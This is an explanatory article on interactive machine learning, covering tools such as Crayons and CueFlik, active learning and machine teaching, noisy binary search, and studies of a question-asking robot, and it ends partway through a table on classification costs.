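# Interactive Machine Learning: How People Train Models Through Feedback

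## What interactive machine learning is

Interactive machine learning is a way of training a model in which a person looks at the model's output, gives feedback, and sees the updated output soon enough to respond again. The person does not need to know how to program. For example, someone who wants a camera to follow a hand can paint over a few patches of skin in a photograph, see which other parts the computer marks as skin, and paint over the mistakes.

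A model is a mathematical rule that turns an input into an output. Its details come from examples, called training data, instead of from a programmer. Each example usually carries a label, which is the correct answer, such as "hockey" for an email about hockey. The model works on features, which are measurable properties of the input, such as whether the email contains the word "goalie". A model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories is a classifier. The learner is the model together with the procedure that updates it. The teacher is the person who gives the learner feedback, which is any input intended to change it. A teacher may be a specialist in machine learning, but the goal is usually for a biochemist or a musician to be able to do the job.

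### Rapid, focused and incremental updates

Interactive machine learning differs from ordinary machine learning in the size and timing of the model's updates. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes these updates as rapid (the model changes immediately after the person's input), focused (only one aspect of it changes) and incremental (the change is small). The paper gives no numbers for any of these, so the definition is imprecise. When a person's action produces a small, immediate change in the model, they can connect the effect with its cause. This lets even someone who doesn't know how the model works train it by trial and error.

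In the ordinary workflow, specialists gather data, select features with help from people who know the subject, try out algorithms, adjust their settings and only then examine the results. After one cycle, the model may have changed in many ways at once. Amershi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a project that Rich Caruana, a machine-learning researcher, began with biochemists in 1998. They wanted to cluster proteins, or group them by the similarity of their helical structure, as a step towards a taxonomy. The specialists would compute a clustering and bring it to a meeting, where the biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small. The specialists would then adjust the formula for measuring protein similarity and recompute everything before the next meeting. In an earlier draft, Amershi and colleagues also write that the biochemists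 could apply their expertise only through these specialists, and that the work took much longer than anyone had expected.

The biochemists' objections were sound and specific, and the specialists could turn them into constraints, but the wait was a problem. Caruana's group later developed algorithms that take in such constraints directly, so a person can look through many alternative clusterings in one sitting.

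The same draft also requires that the person be consciously trying to improve the learner. A website that rearranges itself according to a visitor's clicks does not qualify if the visitor wasn't trying to teach it. Knox's MIT course slides, *Interactive Machine Learning*, likewise require the human to give input on purpose, in a teaching role. This condition makes recommender systems a borderline case. The published version of *Power to the People* calls Amazon's and Netflix's recommendations perhaps the most familiar examples of interactive machine learning, whereas Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, mostly leave them out, partly because many users do not know that an algorithm is learning from them. The stricter definition is more useful for studying feedback, because people who don't know they are teaching a system have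 no reason to check what it learned.

The teacher is also not a supervisor in the sense used in debates about AI oversight. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", accepts that interactive machine learning contains a genuine loop, but points out that such loops were not designed to provide oversight. A teacher's correction changes the learner's later behavior but does not let the teacher veto a deployed system's actions.

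### A session with Crayons

Fails and Olsen (2003), in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, built a program called Crayons for interface designers who wanted to use a camera as an input device but knew nothing about image processing. The difficult part of building such an interface is the pixel classifier, which decides whether each pixel belongs to the thing of interest. Fails and Olsen write that adjusting a classifier by hand could take weeks or months.

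A session begins with the designer loading some photographs and creating a "crayon" for each class, such as skin and background. The designer paints a few strokes of each over the first photograph. The learner trains on the painted pixels, classifies all the others, and displays the result as a translucent coloured layer over the photograph. In Fails and Olsen's example, the first classifier labelled too much of the picture as background and missed much of the hand, so the designer painted more skin strokes there. The second classifier found most of the hand but also marked part of the background as skin. After the designer added a few background strokes there, the third classifier was good enough to keep. The designer then corrects any mistakes in the next photograph, and eventually exports the classifier for use in other software. Fails and Olsen call this process the paint, view, correct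 loop.

Fails and Olsen timed five briefly trained users on four tasks, letting each continue until the classifier agreed with a careful hand labelling on 98% of pixels. Finding skin took 5 minutes 20 seconds on average, and finding a laser spot took 39 seconds. No session lasted more than seven minutes. They conclude that Crayons is at least a thousand times faster than programming by hand, but they ran no hand-programming group, so that figure is an estimate from experience. They also measured the 98% agreement on the same images used for training. The study does show that people with little preparation could train a classifier to a target accuracy in minutes, which had been in doubt.

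In these sessions, users who painted a little, looked at the result, and painted again finished sooner than users who painted many pixels before looking. This observation recurs often in later work. With only five users the evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the reports of four of them, who said they paid attention mainly to which pixels the classifier was getting right and wrong.

### Why the usual assumptions fail

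Crayons departs from all four assumptions that Fails and Olsen attribute to what they call classical machine learning: that there are few features and they are carefully chosen, that training data are limited, that the classifier must still perform very well on new cases, and that training time hardly matters as long as it does not take too many days.

The program's users could not be expected to choose features, so it computed them in bulk. A companion paper, which Knox reproduces, gives more than 150 features for each pixel. They start from six colour values, such as redness and brightness, and add sums of those values over surrounding rectangles of several sizes. Any one task needs between three and fifteen of these features, which the algorithm has to identify. Labels are plentiful. A photograph of 320 by 240 pixels holds 76,800 potential examples, and twenty photographs hold about 1.5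 million. In practice, designers painted around 100,000 because they painted only what needed correcting. The learner had to process all this data in one to three seconds, since a longer pause would break the designer's concentration on the picture.

That time limit ruled out most algorithms. Neural networks took too long to train. Nearest-neighbour methods, which classify a pixel by finding the most similar stored examples, are quick to train but slow to use, and they give useless features as much weight as useful ones. Fails and Olsen chose decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single feature ("is the redness above this threshold?"), that ends in a class. To build one, the algorithm finds the feature and threshold that divide the examples into the two least mixed groups, then repeats the search inside each group. It leaves out features that don't help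 separate the classes, so building the tree also selects the features.

Trying every threshold would still have been too slow, so Crayons examined only the middle twenty percent of each feature's values. Splits near the middle divide the examples roughly in half, which keeps the tree's depth close to the base-two logarithm of the number of examples, or about 17 tests for 100,000 pixels. Fails and Olsen acknowledge that these trees learn less well than they might, but accept this because a designer who can correct a mediocre classifier every few seconds reaches a good one sooner than by waiting for a better algorithm. In a talk also called *Interactive Machine Learning*, Olsen said the whole cycle of annotating, training and seeing the result took four to five seconds on many problems.

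The departure from the third assumption is the most debatable. Fails and Olsen hold that an interactive classifier should quickly reflect the designer's examples and need not predict the designer's intent in new situations, because the designer is there to correct it. This is true during the session, but once the designer exports the classifier, it runs on camera frames that nobody has painted and must again predict what the designer intended.

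### Where the idea came from

Crayons had a close forerunner at the University of Massachusetts. Piater, Riseman and Utgoff (1998), in *Interactively Training Pixel Classifiers*, described a "Teacher" who clicks on wrongly classified pixels and a "Learner" that revises a decision tree after each click and recolours the image. They tested this method on an aerial photograph of Fort Hood in Texas, where the task was to distinguish bare ground, foliage, grass and shadow. An earlier team had selected 16,916 training pixels for this image. A tree built from all of them classified 86.3% of the image correctly. A tree built interactively from 19 clicks on single pixels reached 84.0%, with 9 nodes instead of 143.

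Using 19 labelled pixels instead of 16,916 is an enormous saving in labels, but the saving in human effort is harder to judge. The 16,916 pixels came from four squares on the photograph, which take moments to draw, although the earlier team chose those squares only after extensive experimentation. In the longer 1999 version, Piater and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They trained and tested on the same image, and they used a complete hand labelling of it to pick the best tree from each session, which an ordinary user could not do. Past a certain number of clicks, accuracy stopped rising or even fell. Their explanation is that the remaining errors were unusual cases, and a tree that accommodates unusual cases gets worse at typical ones. A further comparison supports this explanation. When a program picked training pixels at random from the current errors, the resulting classifiers were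 far worse than those trained by people, who were evidently choosing errors that were also good examples of their class.

Ware, Frank and colleagues at the University of Waikato in New Zealand went further in *Interactive machine learning* (2001) and let the user do the learning algorithm's work. Their tool plots the data against two features the user chooses. The user draws a polygon around a group of points, and the polygon becomes a test in a decision tree that separates the points inside from those outside. The user then picks another pair of features and divides the remaining points. The user can also hand any branch of the tree over to an algorithm (Ware, *userClassifier*). The tool is still available as a package for Weka, Waikato's machine-learning toolkit.

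Users who were not experts in the subject often built accurate classifiers this way when a few features were enough for a good prediction. Standard algorithms did better when the answer depended on many features in combination, as one would expect when the user sees only two features at a time. The evidence is thin. *Interpretable Decisions Trees via Human-in-the-Loop-Learning* (Estivill-Castro, Gilmore and Hexel, 2022), which presents a rival tool, points out that the original study had five participants and that a later one with 50 students confirmed several limitations.

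Amershi and colleagues credit Fails and Olsen with introducing the name "interactive machine learning" to researchers in human-computer interaction, though Ware's group had used it as a title two years earlier. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, trace the idea further back, to query learning in the 1980s, in which an algorithm identifies an unknown concept by questioning someone who knows it. Theorists still use the name in roughly that sense. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), a dissertation, applies it to learners that decide which data to acquire. When such a learner selects the examples for a person to label, the usual term is active learning. In machine teaching, the person instead selects what the learner sees, to convey a concept the person already has. *Interactive Training* (2025) distinguishes interactive machine learning from active learning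 because it allows feedback other than labels, such as corrections to a prediction. The ratings and edits that people now give to language models are feedback in the same sense, although the model may be updated long afterward.

### The loop and its two questions

All these systems repeat the same four steps:

1. **Choose.** The teacher or the learner picks the example to look at next.
2. **Show.** The system displays something of the learner's current state.
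3. **Respond.** The teacher gives feedback.
4. **Update.** The learner changes, and the cycle starts again.

In Crayons, the designer chooses a photograph, sees the classifier's output as a coloured layer, and responds with a brushstroke. A new decision tree is ready a few seconds later. *VILOD* (2025), which presents a tool for labelling objects in images, describes much the same cycle, repeated until the user is satisfied. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how people correct the outlines that software draws around objects in images, distinguishes improving the current outline from improving a learner that will be used on later images. A stroke in Crayons is meant to do both, but the designer sees only the first, so their satisfaction can be misleading.

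Most of the difficulty is in the second and third steps. The system has to show the model in a way that lets a person see what is wrong with it, and the person has to give feedback in a form that the learner will interpret as intended. Dudley and Kristensson treat both as filtering problems, because a poor display limits what the person can perceive of the learner and a narrow set of controls limits what they can express.

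A person can correct only what the display shows, and only in terms the learner can use. Crayons let designers adjust the opacity of the coloured layer. When the layer was faint, dozens of small errors beside the hand were nearly invisible, so a designer would have had no reason to paint there. Making it opaque made the errors stand out but hid the hand underneath.

Piater and colleagues encountered the other half of the problem when they trained a learner on a photograph of a house. The learner used six features for each pixel, three for colour and three for how much the colour varied nearby. Some patches of roof and foliage had identical features, so the teacher's labels for them contradicted each other, and more clicking could not have separated them. A teacher who saw only the coloured image might have kept clicking anyway. Inspecting the decision tree would have revealed that examples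 of both classes had ended up in the same leaf and that the learner needed another feature, but the teacher could not have added one with a mouse click.

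## Who chooses the examples, and what one answer is worth

In Crayons, the designer decided where to paint. With active learning, the learner would have chosen, for instance by requesting labels for the pixels it was least certain about. Machine teaching leaves the choice to the teacher, and in mixed initiative the teacher and learner take turns. The choice matters because the teacher's time is limited and some labels improve the classifier far more than others. Labeling a pixel in the middle of a hand that the classifier has already found, for example, changes almost nothing.

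### Asking about the least certain example

Uncertainty sampling is a simple and widely used method of active learning. Suppose the task is to separate emails about hockey from all others, and thousands of the emails are unlabeled.

1. The teacher labels a handful of emails, and the learner trains a first classifier on them.
2. The classifier gives every unlabelled email a probability of being about hockey.
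3. The learner selects the email whose probability is nearest to 0.5 and shows it to the teacher.
4. The teacher labels it, the learner retrains, and the process returns to step 2 until the teacher stops.

If three emails have probabilities of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.10, the learner requests a label for the one at 0.55 because it is closest to 0.5. Ranking the emails by entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, gives the same order. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, entropy is −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p). The three emails have entropies of 0.19, 0.99 and 0.47 bits, out of a maximum of one bit for any yes-or-no answer.

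A probability near 0.5 can have two causes, though. The learner may have seen too few similar examples, in which case a label helps, or the example may be ambiguous to people too, in which case the label is close to random. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) meet this problem when they train a classifier to separate positive words from negative ones. The classifier stays uncertain about a neutral word such as "table" however many labels it receives. They use a version of query by committee, in which the learner draws many classifiers that fit the answers so far, takes the entropy of their average prediction, and subtracts the average of their separate entropies. If one classifier gives a word a 95% chance of being positive and another gives it 5%, the result is 0.71 bits, and the word is worth asking about. If both give "table" 50%, the result is zero.

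### A threshold on a line

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, compare the arrangements on one of the simplest possible classifiers. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, labeled positive if they are at or above a threshold and negative otherwise. The learner must estimate the threshold. Its error is the distance between its estimate and the true value, which is also the share of inputs it will misclassify.

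With n labels at random positions, neighbouring examples are about 1/n apart on average. The threshold could be anywhere between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one, so reducing the error to 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels.

An active learner can use binary search. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. The learner asks about 0.5 and the teacher answers "negative", which rules out the lower half of the line. The learner then asks about 0.75 (positive), 0.625 (negative), and so on. After ten questions, the remaining interval is 1/1,024 wide. Each further question halves the error, whereas halving it with randomly chosen examples takes twice as many labels.

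A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, such as a negative one at 0.6995 and a positive one at 0.7005. The teacher can make the estimate more precise by moving them closer together.

That result depends on the teacher knowing how the learner turns examples into a model. Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner that fits a straight line through the origin. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, one point on the correct line is enough. If it uses ridge regression, which shrinks the slope towards zero, the same point gives the wrong slope. For example, if the correct slope is 2 and the shrinkage penalty is 0.5, the correct point (1, 2) gives a slope of 1.33. To get 2, the teacher has to show the point (1, 3), which is not on the correct line, and few people training a classifier would think of doing that.

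### What one wrong answer costs

Binary search needs only ten questions because it never checks an answer twice. Suppose again that the threshold is 0.7, but the teacher slips on the first question and calls 0.5 positive. The learner discards everything above 0.5, including the true threshold. It then asks about 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, and the teacher correctly answers "negative" each time. After ten questions, nine of them answered correctly, the search has settled at 0.5. The classifier mislabels every input between 0.5 and 0.7, an error of 20%.

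Among 1,000 random labels, the same slip would hardly matter, because about 200 correct negative labels between 0.5 and 0.7 would contradict it. The active learner never collects those labels. It does get nine identical answers in a row, which would happen in only one of 512 searches if the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere in the lower half, but plain binary search does not use this possible sign of the error.

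A noise-tolerant search keeps a probability for every possible position of the threshold and never reduces any to zero. Suppose it assumes that one answer in ten is wrong. After the mistaken first answer, the upper half of the line still has a probability of 10%. The learner then asks at the point that splits the probability evenly. Each correct "negative" multiplies the upper half's share by 1.8, so it rises to 18%, then 32%, then 58%. After three correct answers, the search has recovered from the mistake and its next question falls above 0.5.

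This protection costs extra questions. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out how many are necessary and sufficient when each answer is wrong with probability p, there are n possible positions, and the search may fail with probability δ. The leading terms are:

(1 − δ) · log2(n) / I(p) + 2 · log2(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) · log2((1 − p)/p))

Here I(p) = 1 + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2(1 − p) is the information, in bits, in one answer that has probability p of being wrong. An answer carries 0.53 bits at a 10% error rate and 0.12 bits at 30%. For 1,000 positions and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 24 questions at a 10% error rate and about 110 at 30%, compared with 10 if the teacher is never wrong. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) explains the first term by treating the search as a message of log2(n) bits sent through a noisy channel.

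The formula assumes that errors are independent. A teacher who has misunderstood the category will give the same wrong answer each time, so repeating the question doesn't help. Errors also tend to cluster near the category's boundary, where an active learner makes most of its queries. The dissertation *Interactive Machine Learning* cites a classical result that, when noise is high enough, active learning has no advantage over labeling randomly chosen examples. It proposes letting the classifier abstain on doubtful cases, with a penalty slightly below that of random guessing. The learner then no longer has to settle cases where labels are nearly random, so active learning can again save many labels, even without assuming that noise is low. This suits a medical classifier that can pass doubtful cases to a doctor, but it is less useful for a hand tracker, which has to classify every pixel.

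### Taking turns

People are rarely as good at choosing examples as the ideal teacher in the two-example proof, but a learner that chooses every question wastes what they do know. Suppose the positive inputs form a narrow band covering 1% of the line. Until the learner finds a positive input, every answer is "negative" and binary search can't locate the band's edges. Finding the band may take about a hundred random questions, while the teacher could have pointed to it at once.

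Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, analysed a simple scheme in which the teacher may choose examples or label those the computer chooses. They proved that, for teachers of every ability from optimal to completely unhelpful, this scheme has an advantage over leaving the choice to either side alone. In the threshold problem, for example, the learner has little left to ask if the teacher gives two well-placed examples, and it can still run its own search if those examples are useless.

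They also ran an experiment in which 481 online participants taught a "robot assistant" which car prices were acceptable. In one task, prices ran from 10,000 to 30,000 and the limit was 19,000. Binary search over that range takes about 15 questions, but a teacher can convey the limit with two examples, 19,000 and 19,001. Most people would not think of this pair unprompted, so Suh and colleagues showed or explained optimal teaching sets to some participants, which improved training further. The learner can show people how to choose such examples without knowing the answer itself. Zhu and colleagues suggest using an analogy, such as teaching a threshold of 0.3 with a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31.

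In their conference slides, Zhu, Suh and Amershi (2016) advise, "Do not run active learning. We have a better procedure". The theory supports this for thresholds and intervals on a line. It is harder to say whether people can learn to pick near-boundary pairs of photographs or emails, where nobody can see the boundary.

### Teaching a robot that asks questions

The counts so far weight every question equally, whether or not the teacher welcomes it. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) tested whether people welcome all questions equally, using 24 participants and a humanoid robot called Simon. The teacher had 24 paper pieces of different colours, shapes and sizes on a table, and placed one above another to make a figure. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle on top of any square. The teacher could tell Simon that a figure was or was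 not a house, or test Simon on it. Simon kept a list of the rules that best fitted the labels so far. When it asked a question, it asked the teacher to swap one piece to make a new figure, chosen to split the list as evenly as possible between rules the figure fitted and rules it did not.

Good teaching should take fewer examples than good questions at this task. Whether something is a house depends on three of six features. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the number of examples an ideal teacher needs for such a rule as min(r + 2, n + 1), where r is the number of relevant features and n is the total, so the teacher needs five here. Two houses that differ in every irrelevant feature show which features don't matter, and three near misses, each with one relevant feature changed, show which do. A learner that starts from one house and asks its own questions has 64 possible rules to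 distinguish, so it needs at least six more answers, or seven examples in all.

The participants fell far short of the ideal. When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 taught the rule exactly. Each person also taught Simon in three other modes. In one, it asked a question after every label. In another, it asked intermittently, either after a label that gave it no new information or when more than 80% of the possible figures would give it none. In the last, it asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

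The robot was more accurate in all three modes with questions than when it stayed silent, and it needed fewer labels to reach the exact rule. The three modes did not differ significantly from one another, so occasional questions seem to have worked about as well as constant ones. Practice may account for part of the improvement over the silent robot, because everyone taught that one first. People also taught a different concept in each mode, which makes the comparison less certain.

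Simon needed fewer labels when it asked questions, but this saved no significant amount of time. After each session, the teachers estimated how many future figures Simon would identify correctly. They guessed too high and stopped teaching too early when Simon was silent, whereas when it asked questions they guessed too low and kept teaching after it had learned the rule.

Teachers' estimates of the robot's accuracy were closer to the truth with questions than without. This complicates a common account of the study, given by Amershi and colleagues, that the constant questions annoyed people and worsened their mental model, meaning their own picture of how the robot learned. The evidence for a worse mental model is that some teachers said they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. Some also felt bombarded. Others liked not having to think. One called the constant-question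 mode "really easy because I didn't have to think", and on average teachers rated it the easiest of the four modes.

Two thirds of the teachers, when choosing between the two modes in which Simon asked occasional questions, preferred to invite the questions. The rest preferred to let Simon decide when to ask because that took less effort. Some teachers thought the questions Simon timed itself seemed random, while some who had to invite questions forgot to. Cakmak and colleagues suggest that invited questions suit expert teachers, and that beginners, who give more uninformative examples, may need a robot that asks without being invited.

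The teachers could also ignore questions, and they answered a larger share when Simon asked constantly than when it asked occasionally. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a less demanding robot to get more cooperation. One likely reason is that Simon could request only one swap at a time, so it sometimes asked for a useless figure as a step towards a useful one, and this happened more often in the occasional modes. Some teachers noticed, tested Simon on the figure it had asked for, and found that it already had the answer.

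In an earlier pilot in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz hoped that questions would show the teacher what the robot had not yet learned. Questions can do this, but *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that the most informative question for the learner may look arbitrary to a person, or even mislead them about what the robot has learned.

### Labels, demonstrations and features

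Simon asked only for labels in that study. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) compared label requests with requests for a demonstration and questions about a feature. To see what people ask, they first showed twelve participants videos of simple tasks and let them question the experimenter before trying the tasks themselves. The participants averaged about 41 questions each, and 82% were about features, such as whether the way of gripping a block mattered. Only 14% asked for a label ("was that right?") and 4% for a demonstration.

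In a second experiment, 18 people taught Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink, and answered two scripted questions of each kind.

| Kind of question | Example | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer | Voted easiest to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14.1 | 3.3 | 10 of 18 |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7.4 | 24.1 | 3 of 18 |
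| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 9.6 | 7.2 | 5 of 18 |

A label takes the least time to give, but the robot first has to act out the whole movement, so label and feature questions each take about 17 seconds in total, compared with 31 for a demonstration. Thirteen of the 18 people thought the feature questions were the smartest. The differences in ease were not statistically significant, and some people had trouble understanding the feature questions. Excluding cases where the experimenter had to step in and repeat a feature question, people took about four seconds to answer one.

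Quick answers could also leave things out. One teacher said yes to a way of pouring cereal and later wrote in the survey that it would work only with a full box. Because the questions were scripted, the study could not measure how much each kind of answer would have improved the robot.

### Picking and ranking

*Beyond Labels* measures the information in an answer in bits. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit. If the teacher instead sees four words, picks the most positive and labels it, there are eight possible answers, so an answer carries up to three bits. If the teacher ranks all four words and marks where the positive ones end, there are 24 orders and five places for the mark, which makes 120 possible answers, or up to 6.9 bits.

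To learn from such answers, the learner needs a rule connecting them to the classifier. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues represent each word as a point in a 300-dimensional space, where words with similar uses lie close together, and the classifier is a flat boundary through that space. They found that people's ratings of a word rise roughly linearly with its distance from the boundary. So they assume that a person picks word i from a set with probability exp(k·s_i) divided by the sum of exp(k·s_j) over all the words in the set, where s is a word's distance from the boundary, negative on the negative side, and k measures how reliably people pick the word with the higher s. If k·s is 2, 1, 0 and −1 for four words, the probabilities are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. A ranking is a series of such picks, each from the words that remain. Models of how people compare an agent's behaviours often use the same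 formula.

They then prove a lower limit on the expected number of questions. The limit is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by log2(N), where N is the number of possible answers. By that measure, picking from four words could need a third as many questions as labelling, and ranking four words about a seventh as many. The ratios in their simulations were very close to these.

The questions also take different amounts of time. The researchers timed online participants on sets of two to eight words. Picking and labelling took about 4.0 seconds plus 0.63 seconds for each word in the set, while ranking took about 4.4 seconds per word. The last column shows the total time, which is the time per answer multiplied by the number of answers needed.

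| Question | Most bits per answer | Seconds per answer | Answers to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking cuts the number of answers by 85% but the time by only 42%, and is slightly slower than picking. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore choose questions by expected bits per second. For picking, the best set size was three words. Picking from ten taught the learner more per answer but less per minute. For ranking, the rate kept rising up to ten words, the largest set they considered. Overall, their method cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone, though that figure is somewhat uncertain because nobody in the timing study ranked more than eight words. The best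 choice also depends on the interface. With a different set of response times, their method would have had people pick from just two words.

The answers came from a simulation. For each question, the program drew a score for every word from the spread of real people's ratings and answered according to those scores. Only the response times came from people, and the timing study provides some evidence that real rankings would be worse than simulated ones. It included easy check questions in both formats, such as "happy" against "sad". Of 101 participants, 18 failed at least one check when picking and 38 when ranking. The researchers excluded these people's data for that format, which is reasonable for measuring response times, but a system in use would have to learn from some people like them. What the interface shows beside a question can also change how accurately people answer.

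The theory also assumes that each answer is independent of the earlier ones, given the true classifier and the words on the screen. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue and context may break this assumption. After a run of grim words, a lukewarm one may look positive. A tired teacher may leave most of the words in the order they appeared, and the learner would count this as several bits of evidence. Reaching 75% accuracy with rankings of four words would take one person nearly an hour. Participants in the timing study spent about 20 minutes on it, including instructions, so it cannot show how carefully people rank words after 50 minutes.

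## Showing the model through its outputs

The simplest way to show a teacher what a model has learned is to run it and display the results, as Crayons did with its coloured layer. The teacher then has to infer from the results what is wrong with the model. The labelled pixels of one photograph fit on a screen, but the output for a thousand photographs does not. The designer must therefore choose which outputs to show or how to summarise them, and this choice affects what the teacher does next.

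The smallest display is a single example that needs a label. Rosenthal and Dey (2010), whose work Amershi and colleagues describe in *Power to the People*, tested what other information to show with it. In one study, people sorted strangers' emails into categories and judged whether strangers could be interrupted. In another, they labelled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. In both, people labelled most accurately when they saw enough context and the learner's predicted label, but not how uncertain the learner was.

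Showing a teacher the learner's prediction is risky because the teacher can copy it. Copying raises accuracy when the learner is right but confirms the mistake when it is wrong. The risk is greatest in active learning, where teachers label the examples with the least certain predictions.

### Ranked lists

Fogarty, Tan and colleagues (2008), in *CueFlik*, worked on web image search. A search for "stereo" returned about a thousand pictures, and someone who wanted only product photos had no good way to say so in keywords. In CueFlik, the person drags in a few pictures that fit and a few that don't, and the learner re-ranks the rest. Each picture's score is

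1 − d_P / (d_P + d_N)

where d_P is its distance from the nearest positive example and d_N its distance from the nearest negative one. A picture at distance 1 from a positive example and 3 from a negative one scores 0.75. The distance itself is a weighted sum of differences in colour, brightness, edges, overall shape and texture. The learner sets the weights so that examples with the same label come out close together and the rest far apart. If the positive examples are all mostly yellow and have nothing else in common, colour gets most of the weight.

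Fogarty and colleagues compared the obvious display, a full ranked list, with a split display of only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. Twelve people used both, with and without extra pictures chosen by active learning. For each task, they had a printed sheet of ten target images, which the program had removed from the search results, and tried to train a rule that would rank those images highly. They trained better rules with the split display (p ≈ 0.044), using fewer examples (p ≈ 0.013) and less time (p ≈ 0.024). The active-learning pictures made no significant difference to the quality of the rules.

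People did worse with the full list, even though it contains everything in the split display and more. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that the middle of the list is the problem. It holds the pictures whose classification is least certain, so a teacher who scrolls that far will nearly always find something to correct. Those pictures are often unusual, and as corrections to them accumulate, the learner may start giving weight to irrelevant properties. With the split display, the teacher can stop once the top pictures look like matches and the bottom ones don't. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but Piater and colleagues found something similar when people kept correcting unusual pixels.

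The best matches in the split display are nearly copies of examples the teacher has already given, so labelling them adds little. In *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2009) kept the two panels but filled them with pictures chosen to represent everything the learner was accepting or rejecting.

One of their methods adds pictures to a panel one at a time, giving each candidate a score. The numerator measures how different the candidate is from the pictures already on display. The denominator measures how different it is from those still off it. In simple cases each of these is 1 minus the square of a similarity between 0 and 1. Suppose one picture is on display and four are left:

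- The first is nearly a copy of the displayed picture, with a similarity of 0.9. It scores (1 − 0.81) / 1 = 0.19.
- The second and third resemble each other, with a similarity of 0.8, and nothing else. Each scores 1 / (1 − 0.64) = 2.8.
- The fourth resembles nothing. It scores 1 / 1 = 1.

The algorithm shows one picture from a pair of similar pictures, because it is new to the teacher and also represents the other. A second method finds the main ways the pictures vary and, for each, shows a series of pictures that differ in that way.

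Twenty people tried these overviews and the best-and-worst display, with 42 pictures in each panel. The table gives the average position of the target images among about a thousand results, so lower is better. Amershi and colleagues also looked in each session for the point where the model was about as good as it ever got.

| | Best and worst matches | Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average target position at the best point | 149 | 128 |
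| Time to reach that point | 120 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Average target position at the end | 223 | 178 |
| Total time | 176 seconds | 197 seconds |

Overviews led to better models at both points, and the difference in time to the best point was not significant. But with either display, people kept labelling after the model had peaked, which made it worse. They lost about 50 places with overviews and 74 with best and worst matches, so stopping at the peak would have helped more than using the better display, which gained them 21 places.

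Overviews may even make that moment harder to recognise, because they include less typical pictures, which look worse together than a panel of sure matches. Some of the overviews also showed each picture beside similar ones so that people could see what they had in common. This left less space for different pictures, and the resulting models were worse.

### Going back to an earlier model

Some participants noticed the decline (one said "as I kept going it did worse"), but the program gave them no easy way to return to the earlier model. *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2010) found that letting people revise their work improved the models for difficult concepts.

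The new version of CueFlik had undo and redo, and let people remove individual examples. It also had a history view, with a snapshot of each recent model's top-ranked pictures and a graph of its estimated reliability. People could restore a model by clicking on it. In *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2011) report that people used the revision tools in 68% of the tasks where they had them. One participant said that without these tools, "it felt a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". With the tools, people ended with better models in the same amount of time.

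The history view was less successful. People who had it took more time and more actions but did not build better models. They treated the graph as a score to raise, and one said, "I wanted the graph to go up instead of concentrating on [the results]". *Power to the People* credits both the history view and the revision tools for the better models, but the 2011 paper attributes the improvement only to revision.

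The graph was a poor target because of how CueFlik computed it. The program used leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard method that sets aside one labelled example, trains on the others, checks the prediction for the one left out, and repeats this for every example. The estimate is the share of correct predictions, and here it covers only the pictures the teacher chose to label. Someone who adds five near-copies of an obvious product photo will push the graph up, because each copy is easy to classify from the others, while the rest of the ranking may not improve at all.

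### Counting the errors

When a model has several classes, the usual summary is a confusion matrix. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, so correct predictions lie on the diagonal and every other cell counts one kind of error. The matrix covers all the test examples, but it doesn't show which ones are in each cell. A teacher can see that the model called six cloudy days rainy, but not what those days had in common.

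The teacher can still decide which errors matter most. Kapoor, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Interactive Optimization for Steering Machine Classification*, built a program called ManiMatrix for this purpose. It starts from a trained classifier that gives each example a probability p_i of belonging to class i. Cost_ij is the penalty for choosing class j when the truth is class i. The expected penalty, or risk, of choosing class j is

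Risk_j = Σ_i p_i · Cost_ij

and the system chooses the class with the lowest risk. If every error costs 1 and correct answers cost nothing, this is the most probable class.

Suppose a weather classifier has labelled 50 days, which fall into five groups of ten by predicted chance of rain. The probabilities are accurate, so five of the ten days in the 50% group are rainy. The teacher wants the classifier to label fewer cloudy days as rainy, and raises the penalty for that error from 1 to 3.

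| Probability of rain, cloud, sun | Label when all errors cost 1 | Label after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | Rain | Rain |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | Rain | Cloudy |
| 50%, 20%, 30% | Rain | Sunny |
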